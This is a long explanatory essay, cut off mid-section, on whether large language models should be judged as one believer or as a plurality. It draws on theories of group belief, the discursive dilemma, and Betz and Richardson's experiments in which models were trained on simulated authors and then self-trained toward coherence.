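# Should a large language model be compared to one person or to many when we attribute beliefs, knowledge and rationality to it?

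## The question, and how people and groups are said to believe

People routinely describe large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, in the words they use for each other. They say that a chatbot knows the capital of France, believes a rumour, or is being irrational. They usually judge such descriptions by the standard they would apply to a single person. That standard is open to dispute, because a model learns from the writing of millions of people, can write in the voices of many of them, and may answer the same question in several ways.

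Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether eating an egg every day raises the risk of heart disease, and the answer is yes. An hour later another user asks the same question in a new conversation, and the answer is no. If one doctor gave both answers within the hour, with no new evidence in between, her patients would call her inconsistent. If two doctors gave them, the doctors would disagree and one would be wrong about eggs, but neither need have reasoned badly. If two spokesmen for a health ministry gave them, the ministry would have contradicted itself, although neither spokesman had. The three cases have the same answers but differ in the *unit of comparison*, which is the person, collection of people or organised group that we compare the model to.

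### How a language model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each possible next token is. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as P(token<sub>i</sub> | token<sub>1</sub>, …, token<sub>i−1</sub>), the probability of the token at position i given all the tokens before it. The program then picks one token, usually by *sampling* (drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities), adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation on the longer sequence.

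Sampling alone can produce the egg puzzle. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. Two *runs* (separately sampled answers or separate conversations) will then conflict with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. That figure depends partly on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the program in effect squares each probability and rescales the results, so "yes" rises to about 0.84 and the chance of a conflict falls to about 26%, although what the model has learned stays the same.

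The probabilities come from training. Developers first run the model over text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words, and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, so that it predicts each next token better. The result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Predicting a flat-earth forum well and predicting an astronomy textbook well both lower the model's error, so it has to learn what both kinds of writer tend to say and does not have to settle on one author's view. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through *post-training*, in which they train it further on example conversations and on feedback from people or automated systems about which of several responses is better.

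A training objective does not fully describe what the trained system can do, and post-training optimises a language model for more than predicting tokens. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to do so. So the mechanics above do not settle whether a model believes anything, though they do explain how one model can give two answers.

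### What it takes to attribute a belief

*Attribution* means ascribing a belief, a desire or a piece of knowledge to something in order to explain or predict what it does. The best-known account is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which involves treating a thing as a rational agent. The interpreter works out what the thing ought to believe, given the information it receives, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People often do this when they play chess against a computer. A player might reason that the computer wants to win, so it will take an undefended queen. The player doesn't need to know the computer's code to make this prediction.

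*Interpretationism* turns this method into a theory of belief, on which having beliefs just means being something whose behaviour such attributions explain and predict well. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin 2026), Dennett held that the stance works because it picks out real patterns, which an observer who looked only at the machinery would miss. He therefore did not think this theory made beliefs a convenient fiction. Others, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, think beliefs involve particular structures inside a mind that cause behaviour, so a thing could act in every way like a believer and have no beliefs.

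Interpretationism is the theory more favourable to attributing beliefs to language models, because we can predict what ChatGPT will say fairly well by treating it as a helpful assistant with the beliefs and goals such an assistant would have. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take a pragmatic view. They argue that people attribute unobservable mental states to each other because this lets them predict behaviour well without working through the underlying mechanics, and that the same test could apply to a model. A shorter argument for model beliefs is that models correctly answer that Paris is the capital of France, so they know it, and since knowledge is a kind of belief, they have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out this argument and explains why it is too quick. A system can carry information without believing it, and even a state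 that represents the world need not be a belief. A daydream, for example, represents things, but the person having it is not mistaken if it does not come true. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the data on model beliefs suggestive rather than decisive, and Millière and Buckner note that models' answers shift with the wording of the prompt, which makes it harder to ascribe a stable belief to them.

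How awkward it is depends on the unit of comparison. The intentional stance assumes a roughly rational agent, so the interpreter has to decide whose behaviour to pool before applying it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how two interpretationists, Goldstein and Lederman, handle this. They look for an entity whose behaviour can be predicted well from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. The model as a whole does badly by that measure because its behaviour varies so much from one context to another, and a single conversation does better. In the egg case, no single opinion about eggs predicts both answers, but a separate opinion for each conversation does. Attributing such an opinion is of little use if it predicts only the single word it was inferred from. It becomes more useful when it also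 predicts what the chatbot goes on to suggest for breakfast.

Researchers who test models for beliefs have often treated the model as a single believer. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) required some kind of logical consistency of anything with beliefs, and checked whether a model's answers stayed the same when the question was paraphrased. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) likewise treated contradictory beliefs as a threat to the idea that a model is a coherent character, although it found that models could be fairly consistent on the questions it used. A hundred ordinary people would fail such tests if their answers were pooled, but nobody would conclude that those people had no beliefs. The single-person standard can also be set too high. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) borrows Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for judging non-humans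 against an inflated picture of human competence. Actual people misspeak, forget and change their answers when a question is rephrased, so a fair comparison with one person has to allow for these lapses.

Attributing beliefs to a model does not settle whether it has conscious experiences. Psychologists talk about unconscious attitudes and biases, and biologists explain insect behaviour in psychological terms without first establishing that insects feel anything. Shevlin separates "shallow" concepts such as belief and desire, which depend mostly on patterns of behaviour, from "deep" ones such as pain and nausea, which are tied to particular mechanisms. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly accepts attributions of belief, knowledge and desire more readily than attributions of conscious experience. People also attribute beliefs to groups without implying that the groups are conscious, as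 when a newspaper reports that a court believed a witness.

### What it means for a group to believe something

People often say that groups believe things. *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, by Broncano-Berrocal, collects examples from the internet: a company board believes that a settlement serves its shareholders, Catholics believe a doctrine about salvation, and the market believes that a takeover will go through. These groups have little in common. In a 2014 paper, the philosopher Christian List sorted the attitudes of such groups into three kinds.

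An *aggregate belief* is a summary of what the members of a collection believe, such as the majority view. The members need not know each other or be organised. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (Pettigrew 2022) gives the example of saying that in 1916 Russia believed Rasputin was evil. Most listeners will take this to mean that most Russians thought so.

A *common belief* requires more than agreement. Every member must hold it, believe that the others hold it, believe that the others believe this, and so on. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) reports that, of 22 people who judged the statement that experience is imperative to run a country, 19 agreed with it and 21 expected other people to agree. The first count concerns aggregate belief, while the second is only one step towards common belief, which in List's sense would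 require everybody to believe at every level.

A *corporate belief* belongs to an organised group that is itself an agent. Such a *group agent* forms its own views and acts on them, and the usual examples are courts and company boards. These views can differ from what the members think. On Margaret Gilbert's account, a group believes something when its members have openly expressed their willingness to accept it jointly, and all of them know this. Pettigrew, in an earlier blog post of the same title, discusses a test case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Most members of a group think the horse Cisco is most likely to win a race and Jasper second most likely. The rest favour Whiskey, with Jasper second. The race is about to start, so they all agree to accept that Jasper will win. On Gilbert's account, the group now believes that Jasper will win, although no member thinks he is the most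 likely winner.

Lackey counts this against Gilbert. With more time, the majority would have won the others over to Cisco, and she holds that what a group believes should not depend on how long it had to decide. Pettigrew answers that individual people also reach different conclusions when rushed, and no one denies that they have beliefs. His reply seems right, and it also applies to language models. An answer that changes with the circumstances does not by itself rule out belief, but it matters how much the answer changes and which circumstances change it.

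More broadly, Pettigrew claims that statements about group belief are badly ambiguous, even when the listener knows which of List's kinds is meant. For aggregate belief, one ambiguity is whose beliefs are being summarized. "Russia" means the Russian population in the sentence about Rasputin, but when a historian writes that Russia underestimated Germany's demands at the Brest-Litovsk peace talks in 1917, it means a handful of diplomats.

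What a group believes can also depend on which opinions we count. Pettigrew imagines 100 people who watch 100 safety tests on a batch of pencil sharpeners and who all accept that the batch is safe exactly if it passed every test. Each tester comes to believe that the batch passed 99 of the tests, but the test left out is different for each tester. No tester believes that the batch is safe, yet each test has 99 testers who believe the batch passed it. Counting opinions on the tests therefore implies that the group believes the batch is safe, while counting opinions on safety gives the opposite result. This is a case of the *discursive dilemma*, in which majority votes taken sentence by sentence can be jointly inconsistent although every voter is consistent. Pettigrew thinks that the group does believe the batch is safe. For Rasputin he would instead count opinions on the conclusion itself,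 because the interest there is in how widespread the opinion was, whatever its grounds.

Finally, it can be unclear how many members must believe something for the group to believe it. In the Brexit referendum, 52% of voters chose to leave the European Union, and Broncano-Berrocal notes that people can reasonably disagree about whether this makes it true that "Brits believe" the country should leave. Some groups also give some members' opinions more weight than others'. In one of his examples, two experts whose opinions count for five points each outweigh eight non-experts with one point each, so the group holds an opinion that most of its members reject.

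Context often resolves this, but only for listeners who already know a good deal about the group. A true statement may give other listeners a false impression, so Pettigrew recommends that people stop ascribing beliefs to groups in many contexts. He also loosens List's idea of corporate belief. He argues that a group's rules can determine what it believes on some matter even if the group has no desires and cannot act, and so is not an agent.

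Comparing a model to many people can therefore mean several things. The claim that a model believes eggs are harmful could mean that most of the relevant writers in its training text thought so, that most of its runs give that answer, or that its developer trained it to give that answer as a kind of official position. One of these can be true while the others are false.

### Three ways in which a model is plural

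A *plurality* here means several people taken together, whether or not they form a group with views of its own. Three features of a language model make it natural to compare it to a plurality.

The people who wrote a model's training text are an actual plurality who have (or had) beliefs, though most of them never met. The nearest thing to an outright statement of the plural comparison is about these writers. The 2025 evaluation of commonsense knowledge reports that several researchers regard models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", and it then uses models to generate a hypothetical population of respondents. This raises Pettigrew's question about whose beliefs go into the summary. For the egg question, the crowd could be everyone who wrote the training text, or only those who wrote about diet.

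A model can write as many *characters*, meaning the speakers, real or invented, in whose voices texts are written, such as a cardiologist or a farmer who sells eggs. Characters do not correspond one to one with authors, since one novelist creates dozens of them and a stock figure like the country doctor draws on thousands of writers. Shevlin compares language models to "exquisite corpse", the Surrealist parlour game in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result usually makes sense although no one person is its author. He thinks the comparison suits base models, which drift between voices, much better than today's assistants, which post-training has given a fairly steady personality.

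Another option is to count runs, meaning individual conversations. Beckmann and Butlin explain that counting machines does not work, because successive steps of one conversation may run in data centres in different states, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. Conversations make better units because information flows inside them. As the model produces each token, its attention mechanism uses internal results from the earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 such links for a prediction with 100 earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). Separate conversations have no such links between them, although some products carry stored notes from one to the next. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation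 to the next, which is too little to make a lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin's count is a good answer to the claim that so little connects the steps, but it does not settle whether these connections are the kind that make a mind.

Many runs of a model differ from a group of people because the runs all share the same weights, so a thousand runs that agree do not provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence. The three kinds of plurality also vary separately, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others. For example, a thousand conversations with one assistant are many runs of one character, while a scene from a play with five parts is one run with five characters.

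Comparing a model with a person or a group proposes a standard for judging it, without claiming that the model is a person or a group. The standard for a loose collection of people is lenient about contradiction, because its members can disagree without any of them being irrational. But an organised group, such as the health ministry, can be held to as strict a standard as an individual, so comparing a model with a group does not always excuse its contradictions.

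### Four answers

One answer to the title question is that a large language model should be compared to one person. Every educated adult has also learned from many authors, and nobody treats her as a crowd for that reason. Defenders of this answer count the model as one because a single system now speaks, usually in a consistent manner, and people predict it successfully by treating it as one speaker. They must then explain the egg case, either as a lapse of the kind people also commit or by saying that each conversation has its own speaker.

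Another view is that a model should be compared to many people. On this view, conflicting responses across runs are like a spread of opinion, and we should ask how they are distributed rather than what the model "really" thinks. Arguments for this appear in several literatures, from survey research to the philosophy of group belief. The worry is that the comparison might excuse too many mistakes, since almost any mistake can be treated as the view of somebody in the crowd.

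A sceptic may reject both comparisons. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan 2022) allows that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, but nobody means it literally when they say that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was. The bare model cannot check its words against the world or against other speakers. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to say that a simple chatbot built around such a model has beliefs, but that it is still false. His own summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute limits his argument to disembodied language models and says that his concern is how people use words like "believes", rather than some hidden fact about belief. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* describes an experiment in which leading models and human participants judged the reliability of news headlines. Their verdicts were often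 similar, but the models' justifications reflected patterns in language, while the humans cited outside facts and experience. If that is right, then a match with human answers, whether one person's or a thousand people's, shows little about belief. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reasons a model gives are an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite findings that the quality of a model's written reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its final answer is correct.

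The remaining answer uses different units for different mental states, or for different parts of the system. Beckmann and Butlin are open to this, and suggest that language models might host minds of more than one kind. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann 2026) describes a multiplicity of mechanisms in the successive layers of a model, rather than of authors, characters or runs. Queloz and Beckmann compare these mechanisms to a jury that sits in relays. Each morning a fresh panel reads some of the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own, good or bad, until the jury reaches a verdict. They distinguish this from the familiar puzzle of many minds that combine into one group agent, because here something that looks like one mind consists of parts that are not minds.

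They concede that human brains also contain many different systems. But in people the relevant abilities go together reliably enough that someone who can explain a thing can usually apply it too, and this inference is much less safe for models. It may therefore make sense to attribute understanding to a particular mechanism, an opinion to a character, and a range of opinions to the model as a whole. Advocates of this approach have to say which unit goes with which question before they look at the answers, because otherwise they can always pick the unit that supports the conclusion they wanted.

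## A model trained on the writings of a simulated society

Arguments for comparing a language model to many people often begin with its training text. If a model answers each question as most of the people who wrote that text would, it could contradict itself even if none of them did. This is hard to check for a commercial model, because nobody knows what each of its millions of authors believed. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, therefore simulated small societies whose members' beliefs they knew exactly, trained language models on the members' writings, and compared the models' answers with those beliefs.

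The simulation was meant to explain a familiar kind of inconsistency. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from 2019, gave answers implying that Warsaw is north of Berlin, Berlin is north of Paris, and Paris is north of Warsaw. A person who said all this would be confused about the geography, but a group can produce the same pattern by majority vote even if each member's beliefs are consistent.

### Three authors and a circle

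Suppose three authors rank the tennis players x, y and z from tallest to shortest. Author 1's order is x, y, z; author 2's is y, z, x; and author 3's is z, x, y.

| | Is x taller than y? | Is y taller than z? | Is z taller than x? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Author 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Author 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The *vote ratio* of a sentence is the share of authors who affirm it. Here it is two thirds for all three sentences. If a model gives the majority's answer to each question, its answers will therefore be that x is taller than y, y is taller than z, and z is taller than x. These can't all be true, and no author believes all three. Pettigrew's pencil-sharpener testers faced the same discursive dilemma.

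One person who gave these three answers would have made a mistake in reasoning, but the answers are correct as a summary of what three people think, because a majority holds each view.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that the problem is general. When a set of questions has logical links among three or more of them, no rule for combining opinions can have all six of the properties they want from it. The rule should accept any consistent opinions, produce a consistent result, give everyone equal weight, and not favour one set of opinions over another. It should also settle each question using only people's opinions on that question, and its result should not change when one more person comes to agree with it. Dietrich and List think the last two properties are the easiest to question. In the example, a rule could avoid the circle if it settled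 whether z is taller than x partly from what the authors think about y.

### Where the contradiction comes in

The vote ratios themselves do not contradict each other. If we pick one of the three authors at random and ask her about the players, the chance that she says x is taller than y is two thirds, and the chance is the same for each of the other two sentences. These probabilities are consistent because they all follow from the same random choice, in which each author's ranking has a one-in-three chance of being picked.

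With three players, any ranking makes at most two of the three sentences in the circle true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2. In the example they add up to exactly 3 × 2/3 = 2. The same limit applies to any number of consistent authors, as long as they all answer every question, because averaging their answers gives the same probabilities as picking one of their rankings at random.

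The contradiction appears only when someone counts each two-thirds figure as a plain yes. A single person who thought the three rankings equally likely would also believe each sentence to degree two thirds. If she had to answer yes or no, she might say yes three times while knowing that at least one answer was wrong. So we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether we are dealing with one unsure person or with three people who are sure of different things.

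Sampling can bring the contradiction back. Suppose a model says "yes" to each question with probability two thirds, and we ask the three questions in separate conversations. It will say yes to all three with probability 8/27 and no to all three with probability 1/27. Both sets of answers form a circle, so the model contradicts itself a third of the time. A model that picked one author at random and kept to her ranking would never contradict itself, although it would say yes to each question just as often.

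This coherence also depends on every author answering every question. Suppose all the authors agree on the order x, y, z from tallest to shortest, but they only compare neighbours in the ranking, so none writes that x is taller than z. Betz and Richardson count a silent author as half a vote, so the vote ratios are 100% for x over y, 100% for y over z, and 50% for x over z. Although the authors all agree, their combined view is incoherent as a set of probabilities, because if the first two sentences are certain, the third must be too.

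Leaving silent authors out of the count does not solve the problem either. Suppose author 1 writes only that x is taller than y, author 2 only that y is taller than z, and author 3 only that z is taller than x. Everyone who writes about a given pair agrees, so all three ratios are 100% and add up to 3. Ordinary text is more like this case, since the training data doesn't record who said nothing on a topic.

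### The experiment

Betz and Richardson's simulated authors write in an artificial language with 200 player names and two relations, which we can read as "taller than" and "shorter than". Each author has a strict ranking of some of the players and no opinion about the rest. Authors write only what they believe, and every belief they can express is equally likely to appear in their texts. The texts also contain short arguments. An author who has written that a is taller than b, and b taller than c, may then conclude that a is taller than c.

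Each society had 5, 15 or 25 authors, who all shared the same ranking of a set fraction of the players: none, a quarter, half or three quarters. In half of the societies, authors could write about any pair of players they had ranked. In the others, they could compare only players fewer than 50 places apart in their own ranking, which left more than half of their beliefs unexpressed. Betz and Richardson created five societies for each of the 24 combinations of these settings, or 120 in all. Each society produced 101,000 texts, 1,000 of which were reserved for evaluation.

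Betz and Richardson trained a separate model on each society's texts. The models used the design of T5, a standard language model, but started from random weights, so they learned only from what the simulated authors had written. During training, they filled in missing parts of texts and continued texts from their openings. To measure a model's degree of belief that a is taller than b, the researchers hid the relation in that sentence and recorded the probability the model gave to "taller than". They showed the model only this sentence, so the input contained no clue to a particular author.

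Betz and Richardson then compared these degrees of belief with the vote ratios on random samples of 1,000 sentences. The table gives the mean squared difference they report for sentences that no author could state and for those that more than two thirds of the authors could state.

| Authors | Pairs they could write about | No author could state the sentence | More than two thirds could |
|---|---|---|---|
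| 5 | any they had ranked | 0.179 | 0.024 |
| 15 | any they had ranked | 0.117 | 0.022 |
| 25 | any they had ranked | no such sentences | 0.018 |
| 5 | fewer than 50 places apart | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| 15 | fewer than 50 places apart | 0.156 | 0.014 |
| 25 | fewer than 50 places apart | 0.156 | 0.010 |

When most authors could state a view, the models matched the vote fairly well. The square roots of the figures in the last column range from 0.10 to about 0.15, so the models typically differed from the vote by 10 to 15 percentage points, which is enough to turn a narrow majority into a minority.

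The models behaved differently on sentences that no author could state. The vote ratio of such a sentence is exactly one half, so the squared difference can't exceed 0.25. A mean of 0.197 implies that the models typically gave these sentences a probability near 6% or 94%, whereas a model that simply tallied votes would have given them 50%. Some of these confident probabilities may have been good inferences, since a model trained on text saying that a is taller than b, and b taller than c, has grounds for placing a above c. Others may have been baseless, and the averages can't separate the two.

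### How inconsistent the models were

The worst models violated up to one in five of the constraints that Betz and Richardson tested. Across the 120 societies, the models' violation rates correlated with those of the simulated authors' vote ratios (r = 0.54). Betz and Richardson take this as strong evidence that the models inherited their inconsistencies from the vote, "for lack of an alternative explanation".

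This seems too strong. A correlation of 0.54 means that differences between the societies' vote ratios account for about 29% of the variation in the models' violation rates. Some of the violations in the models trained on divided societies could also be ordinary learning errors because, as Betz and Richardson say themselves, a diverse corpus makes it harder for a model to memorise facts consistently.

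The figure of one in five also depends on their test. For three sentences that cannot all be true, the test adds up the two lowest degrees of belief and counts a violation if the sum is more than 1. This catches every triple that would produce three yeses and every triple whose probabilities add up to more than 2, but it also catches harmless cases. The three-author example fails because 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, even though its probabilities are coherent. Degrees of belief of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 also fail, although they add up to less than 2 and would give the consistent answers no, yes and yes. The test also misses some circles made of three noes, such as the one that degrees of belief of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to how often the models contradicted themselves.

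Better evidence of incoherence comes from a follow-up. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained 60 models on a similar artificial language and tested them directly against the rules of probability. The models followed the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. But their degrees of belief depended on the order in which they received two pieces of information, and they did badly on Bayes' theorem, which relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. An exact average of consistent authors who answered every question would not fail in either way if it took in new information by keeping only the authors who agreed with it. Disagreement among authors therefore doesn't fully explain these failures, which are more likely due to authors leaving some questions unanswered and to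 imperfect learning.

### Training a model on its own conclusions

Betz and Richardson then tried to remove the inconsistencies. They took the idea from reflective equilibrium, a method described by the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. A person using it goes back and forth between general principles and particular judgments, adjusting both until they fit. The version in the experiment requires only that a believer keeps examining small parts of her belief system, improves the logical fit within each part, and gradually settles on a more coherent whole.

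In the 2022 study, Betz and Richardson put each model through 600 rounds of this self-training and repeated the whole procedure four times per model. In every round they drew 200 prompts from sentences the model strongly believed, and the model continued each prompt in five ways. They discarded malformed sentences and kept only those from longer texts that the model had scored highly. Then they hid the relation in each remaining sentence and trained the model to fill it in.

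The example of the three players shows how this can work. Suppose a model starts from the sentences that x is taller than y and y is taller than z. It has learned from the authors' arguments how such texts continue, so it writes that x is taller than z, although it gives that sentence on its own a probability of only one third. Training the model on the sentence raises this probability, and after enough rounds the circle disappears.

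In the diverse societies with 15 authors who could compare only nearby players, the rate of violations fell from roughly 15% to less than 4%. Betz and Richardson found no comparable improvement when they gave the models more of the original texts instead. A model could in principle pass the test by becoming unsure of everything, since degrees of belief of one half never violate it. Many models did become less certain at first, but they became more certain and more consistent as self-training continued.

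Betz and Richardson call this rational belief revision because of how it happened. Nobody had programmed the models to be consistent. Most sentences in the texts they generated had no logical connection to earlier ones, but far more followed from earlier sentences than contradicted them. Sometimes a model's own text led it to a sentence to which it had assigned a low probability, and training on that sentence changed its view. This resembles a person accepting an unwelcome conclusion because it follows from what she already believes.

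The comparison is fair, but it covers only coherence, which is one part of rationality. If the model in the example had started from the sentences that y is taller than z and z is taller than x, the same process would have led it to rank y above x. Each of the three rankings removes the circle equally well, and the authors' votes don't favour any of them. The simulation also contains no facts about the players' heights, so it cannot show whether self-training brings a model closer to the truth.

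Self-training changes what we should compare the model to. Before self-training, the model's views are roughly a tally of the authors' views. Afterwards, its view on one question depends on its views on others, which cannot happen under a rule that settles each question separately. Its views then need not match those of any author or of the majority. They are more like the views of someone who has read all the authors and made up her mind, or of a committee that has talked through its disagreements.

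In the follow-up study, Betz and Richardson tested how the models took in new information. They chose a statement that contradicted something all the simulated authors had agreed on, and introduced it in different ways. Models that continued self-training came to believe the statement and adjusted related beliefs, but only roughly as probability theory requires, so they were "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". A model trained on the statement alone also accepted it, but its other beliefs became badly inconsistent.

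### From the toy language to natural language

Betz and Richardson admit that none of this shows why large models contradict themselves. The artificial language can only compare two players at a time. It has no way to express "all" or "possibly", and no ambiguous words. They offer their account as an addition to other explanations, and say researchers would have to probe models trained on natural language to find out how much it explains.

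There is a theoretical reason to expect it to explain less for questions of plain fact. Dietrich and List extend a result by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions independently, are all equally reliable, and are each more likely than not to be right. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on every question. Since truths can't contradict each other, the chance of contradictory majorities approaches zero.

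Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, and people who write on the internet certainly do not judge independently. But the simulated societies had almost no internal agreement. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and its median for these societies was 0.055. Actual writers agree far more than this about where cities are. Most of those who have written on the matter are unlikely to place Paris north of Warsaw, so XLM-RoBERTa's answers probably had a simpler cause, such as ignorance of geography. Betz and Richardson's other example is a better candidate. Delphi, a model designed to make moral judgments, answered that it is wrong to hurt a cat to save a dog, wrong to hurt the dog to save the cat, and wrong to let both die. People do disagree about such cases, and each of these answers might have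 majority support.

Some later work on natural language supports parts of the account. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) asked three language models to rate, from 0 to 100, how often people make statements of a given type. For each model, these ratings helped predict whether it would classify a statement as true or false in a separate fact-checking task. This fits the idea that models treat common claims as true. But the ratings were the models' own estimates, not counts from the training text. A model might also rate a claim as common because it already treats it as true.

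*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) offers a rival explanation. It traces differences in how models handle logically equivalent facts to how often the people or things in question appear in the training data. Such an imbalance could make a model inconsistent even if everyone who wrote its training text agreed. Researchers could test the two explanations against each other on a model whose training text is public. They would count how many documents affirm each of three linked sentences, then check whether the model's contradictions occur mainly where the majorities form a circle.

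*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) turns the remedy, reflective equilibrium, into training methods for large language models and reports that they made the models more accurate and truthful. These results go beyond the simulation, which could measure only coherence. They support the idea that training for coherence can help large models, but not the claim that the models' inconsistencies come from conflicting authors.

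### The argument from many teachers

A model trained on the simulated society's writings gets its opinions from many people, but that alone doesn't mean we should judge them as the opinions of many people. Educated adults and children also learn from many people, and we still count each of them as one person. We don't excuse a child's contradictions because the child learned the conflicting claims from two different relatives.

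Defenders of the plural comparison can reply that people do more than collect opinions. A child who hears from one uncle that dogs are dangerous and from another that they are harmless may notice the conflict. She can ask her mother, watch some dogs, or stop trusting the uncle who has been wrong about other things. By contrast, DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary of the two studies by Betz's research group, describes the views a model acquires in ordinary pre-training as "hearsay", because nothing in that training makes the model reflect on them critically.

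This reply is better than the original argument, but it changes the question from where opinions come from to how they are combined. The contrast also matters only if people filter what they hear substantially more than models do. That claim needs evidence, because adults repeat plenty of hearsay and hold inconsistent opinions.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures how much models filter. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model assigned to it and to all the wrong solutions his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The study's larger models,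 when trained without any errors, scored above 96%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 59%, and models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters scored about 55 to 57%. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed one false rule, the larger models scored between 49 and 51%, showing no preference for the truth. Krestnikov has no explanation for the one exception, a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in a problem. He also found no filtering in a test on Wikipedia text in which he swapped names consistently, changing every "France" to "Japan", for example.

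These models were much closer to a tally than to a critical reader, though they slightly favoured correct solutions over random errors, which a pure tally would not do. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger. It is also unclear how well a person would do in the same position. A pupil whose two teachers used different rules for multiplication, and who had nothing to count with, might also have no good way to choose between them.

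The obvious next step is to give volunteers the same task, having them read texts by simulated authors with conflicting rankings and then answer questions about pairs of players. If their answers formed circles about as often as the majority vote does, that would cast doubt on the supposed difference between people and models. Far fewer circles would be evidence that people integrate what they read in a way that ordinary pre-training does not.

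Another test would measure whether a model learns which authors to trust. Researchers could label each text with its author's name and include one author who makes many false claims that are easy to check. They could then see whether the model discounts that author's other claims when it cannot verify them otherwise. A reader who filters her sources would start to doubt those claims, while a tally would still count them in full. A model that discounted them, and also revised related beliefs when it learned something new, would be using its sources much as a sensible individual does. A model that did neither should be compared to a crowd because of how it combines opinions, regardless of how many authors it had learned from.

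## One model writing as many characters

Betz and Richardson questioned their models about one pair of players at a time, with no surrounding text. People who use a language model usually type several sentences first, and those sentences contain clues about who might be writing. A model that uses these clues can give answers that match one author's views in one text and a different author's in the next, so its answers need not follow the majority.

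### Why it pays to infer the author

Suppose three authors each wrote a third of a model's training text. They write only what they believe, and they are equally likely to write about any pair of the tennis players x, y and z. From tallest to shortest, author 1 ranks the players x-y-z, author 2 ranks them y-z-x and author 3 ranks them z-x-y. If someone asks the model whether z is taller than x, with no preceding text, it should favour "yes" by two to one, since authors 2 and 3 both think so. But if the question follows a passage that says x is taller than y and y is taller than z, the model should answer that x is taller than z. Author 2 rejects the passage's first claim and author 3 rejects its second, so only author 1 could have written it.

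An ideal predictor uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that each author is the one writing. It multiplies each author's share of the training text by the probability that she would have written the passage, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Its prediction is the average of the authors' answers, weighted by these probabilities.

| Text so far | Authors who could have written it | Probability that z is taller than x |
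|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 2 and 3 | 2/3 |
| x is taller than y | 1 and 3 | 1/2 |
| x is taller than y, and y is taller than z | 1 | 0 |
| y is taller than x | 2 | 1 |

Real text is less consistent. If every author reversed one comparison in ten, the passage in the third row would leave author 1 with a probability of 82% and the others with 9% each. The chance that the writer goes on to put z above x would be about 25% instead of zero.

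Training pushes a model towards inferring the author, because doing so improves its predictions. Nobody has to program this in, but the model must be trained on enough text of each kind to tell the authors apart. After the passage that fits only author 1, for example, a model that tallied votes would give "x is taller than z" a probability of one third, while a model that inferred the author would give it nearly 1.

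In that example, logic alone would give the same answer, because "x is taller than y" and "y is taller than z" together imply "x is taller than z". The last row of the table distinguishes inferring the author from drawing logical consequences. The sentence "y is taller than x" implies nothing about z, but only author 2 would write it. A model that inferred the author would raise the probability that z is taller than x to 1, whereas a model that only drew logical consequences would leave it at two thirds.

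Author inference also changes how often the model contradicts itself. When the model received the three questions about the circle in separate conversations, a third of its sets of answers were contradictory. If the same model inferred authors perfectly and received all three questions in one conversation, it would never contradict itself, because its first answers would rule out the authors who disagreed with them. Such a model would be like one person within each conversation, even though it is like many people across conversations.

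### Andreas's incoherent encyclopedia

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) turned this idea into a general account of what language models do. He claimed that when models predict text, they sometimes form partial representations of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions. He also claimed that these representations influence what the model writes, much as a person's intentions influence what she says.

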